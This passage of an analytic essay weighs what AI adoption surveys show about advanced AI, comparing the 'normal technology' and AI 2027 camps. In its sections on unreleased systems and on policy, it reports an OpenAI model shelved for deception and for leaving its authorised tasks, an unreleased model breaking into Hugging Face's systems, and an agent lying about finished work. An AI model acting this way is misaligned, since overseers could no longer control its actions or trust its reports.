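The argument is sound, but it shows only that a low count is weak evidence against advanced AI. It provides no evidence that advanced AI exists, because the count would also be low if AI weren't much use. Anyone who explains a low count by a lag should say how long the lag is. If firms typically take 18 months to choose and approve new software, their survey answers in November 2026 reflect the models available in May 2025, and the effect of today's models should appear in surveys around May 2028. If those surveys show no change, the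 lag is a poor explanation for the low count.

Narayanan divides the process into four stages with different lags: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations change how they work. Surveys mostly measure early adoption. The share of firms using AI could approach 100% before much adaptation had begun, and Narayanan thinks adaptation has barely begun even in software engineering.

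### What the two main camps now predict

On 10 November 2026, the two best-known camps in this dispute both published new statements.

The first camp began with *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

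Software shows how such a bottleneck works. Narayanan thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that AI isn't compressing the rest, such as working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding ten times faster and left everything else alone, the time needed for a project would fall to:

2/3 + (1/3) / 10 = 70% of what it was

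The engineer would be about 1.4 times as productive, and only 1.5 times as productive even if coding were instant. Narayanan also points to translation, where AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

On this view, the share of people and firms using AI can rise quickly, but large changes in output and jobs should come much later. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) interprets the current figures this way and calls the spread of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

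The other camp is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. It defines this milestone as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

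Their main new evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the group that tests AI's abilities. According to 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined scale of test scores, and guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. That implies:

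1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

AI was therefore making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their original scenario. Their assessment has changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%.

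The METR estimate is important but uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure was explicitly a guess, and the public version of the report leaves out the detailed evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. Kapoor and colleagues would also expect faster progress on tests with clear answers, so the estimate doesn't show that AI can do the open-ended part of research.

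A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't imply soaring adoption in 2026. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agreed that AI would spread through the economy fairly gradually until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They disagree about how soon strong AGI will arrive and what will happen afterwards. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that once AI is improving itself, the normal-technology camp's reasoning about what AI can't do will no longer apply. Narayanan replies that some bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

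*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI 2027 team, uses one measure of deployment in its forecasts, the revenue of the leading AI company. It reports that this revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a combined scale of AI test scores. Revenue has the advantage of having no ceiling, whereas an adoption rate can at most quadruple once 25% of firms use AI, however much more each firm uses. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company spends on customers. The forecasters give most weight to direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they find it easier to estimate that speed-up at the point when AI could replace human programmers than to estimate the company's revenue at that point.

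### How much an adoption rate should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two views. It depends on how probable the evidence would be under each of them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability if the rapid view is right / probability if the gradual view is right)

Suppose someone initially thinks the rapid view (AI takes over AI research in 2027) and the gradual view (its effects take decades) are equally likely, so the odds are 1. The table applies the rule separately to three pieces of evidence, using invented probabilities.

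| Evidence | Probability on the rapid view | Probability on the gradual view | Belief in the rapid view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of firms use AI in late 2026 | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| AI nearly doubles one AI company's research speed | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| The share of firms using AI jumps from 25% to 80% in a year | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |

How far evidence should move someone between two views depends only on the ratio of its probabilities on those views. Learning that a quarter of firms use AI lowers this person's probability only from 50% to 44%, because that figure was fairly likely on both views. The jump to 80% of firms would be far more informative, even though it is improbable on either view, because it is ten times as probable on one as on the other.

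Adding similar surveys would do little to make up for weak evidence. Ten surveys of American firms in the same month largely measure the same fact, so together they deserve little more weight than one good survey. Treating them as ten independent results, each with the same ratio of 0.8, would wrongly push belief in the rapid view below 10% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Adoption rates should be better evidence of which camp is right around 2030, when those who expect rapid change predict a transformed economy and those who expect gradual change predict one still adapting. That would be too late for anyone who has to prepare for 2027. Evidence about AI research inside the companies would change minds in both camps sooner, since Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Asterisk, acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

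### What a few systems can do

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. This was less than three weeks after the survey that produced the Census Bureau's 25% figure. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, and a 76,000-line version appeared soon afterwards.

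A rough calculation shows how little deployment a result like this needs. Suppose a line of Lean averages 20 tokens and one instance writes 100 tokens a second. (Both figures are illustrative.)

- The long proof: 17,000,000 × 20 / 100 = 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days
- The short proof: 76,000 × 20 / 100 = 15,200 seconds, or about 4 hours

One instance could therefore have written out the longer proof in under six weeks. Finding the proof surely took much more work than writing it down, but even if the search used 1,000 times as many tokens as the proof contains, the total would be 340 billion, less than 2% of what Epoch AI estimated GPT-5 produced in one day in October 2025. A survey of firms would not have detected any of this work, because Anthropic would have counted as one firm that uses AI both before and after it.

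The proof is overwhelming evidence of task capability. It also removes some of the doubt about depth, since Chen and colleagues had placed revolutionary discoveries at a level they didn't think models had reached by February. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to do best at work like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Alpöge also guided the work part of the way, though he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

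OpenAI's research is better evidence of breadth. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

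The 46% is a share of the tasks that people at OpenAI chose to give agents, not of all the company's research. The rise since March could therefore come partly from researchers learning which tasks suit an agent. If they had started handing over harder tasks, the figure would understate the agents' improvement. Either way, it describes AI that can do much of a researcher's work but can't do most of it without help.

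These agents are few compared with the number of people who use chatbots. If 2,000 researchers each ran ten at once (again an illustration), there would be 20,000 agents, compared with more than a billion ChatGPT users. Yet the agents could affect the future of AI much more than everyday chatbot use does, because they help build the next model.

### Systems that public counts miss

Internal deployment is especially hard to count because the company that builds a system is also its user, so there is no sale and often no product name. Outsiders know about the agents in OpenAI's report only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Epoch AI estimates that in October 2025 more than half of OpenAI's chips were doing work that would not show up in any count of users, though much of that work was training and experiments.

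Some models never reach the public. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

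A count of released models or of users would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI's staff had run it at least for testing. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer shows that a model can cause trouble without having any customers. Public counts tend to miss the newest models, which are also the ones whose behaviour people know least about.

People can also overestimate unreleased models, which aren't necessarily more capable than released ones. A company might describe an internal model as a great advance when outsiders can't check, and a model may have been shelved because it was bad at its job as well as unsafe.

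Counting internal agents would help less than measuring what they do. Useful figures would include the computing power a company gives to its own agents, the share of research tasks they finish alone, and how much they speed up research. METR collected evidence of this kind when it visited Anthropic, but outsiders can't see all of it. Both camps in Asterisk's joint essay consider secrecy about rapid improvement dangerous and want the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities and safety incidents.

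### Present harms and future risks

People often connect the question of whether advanced AI is here with a dispute about priorities. Some argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, such as wrongly rejecting people for jobs or benefits. Others worry that focusing on today's harms leaves nobody preparing for much more capable systems.

The number of AI systems in use doesn't show whether advanced AI is already here. Present harms can occur without advanced AI, since even a simple formula can treat people unfairly. A single capable system inside one company could cause a disaster in the future, even if it were never widely deployed. Someone could consistently believe that present harms and future risks are both serious, or that neither is.

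The claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

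That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that every worry about the future replaces one about the present. But participants didn't have to give anything up to read a few headlines. A regulator with ten inspectors who sends six to examine frontier models has four left to check automated benefits decisions, however concerned everyone is about both. Money, expert staff and parliamentary time are limited in a way that concern isn't, and the experiments didn't measure how governments or research funders divide them.

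How much the two compete therefore depends on the policy. In Asterisk's joint essay, the two camps agreed on independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and not giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Most of these measures would help with both kinds of harm. An auditor who discovers that an agent lies about finishing its work has found a problem that affects customers today and would matter more in a more capable system. OpenAI's reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were similar.

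Other policies do force a choice. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Slowing the development of new models would do little for someone wrongly refused benefits by an old scoring system. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to make society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which they call resilience, central because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The AI 2027 team says in the joint essay that solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect other ways of controlling it to fail. A funder choosing between the two approaches can learn a good deal from whether the agents inside AI companies are starting to do the open-ended part of research, but almost nothing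 from the number of firms using AI.
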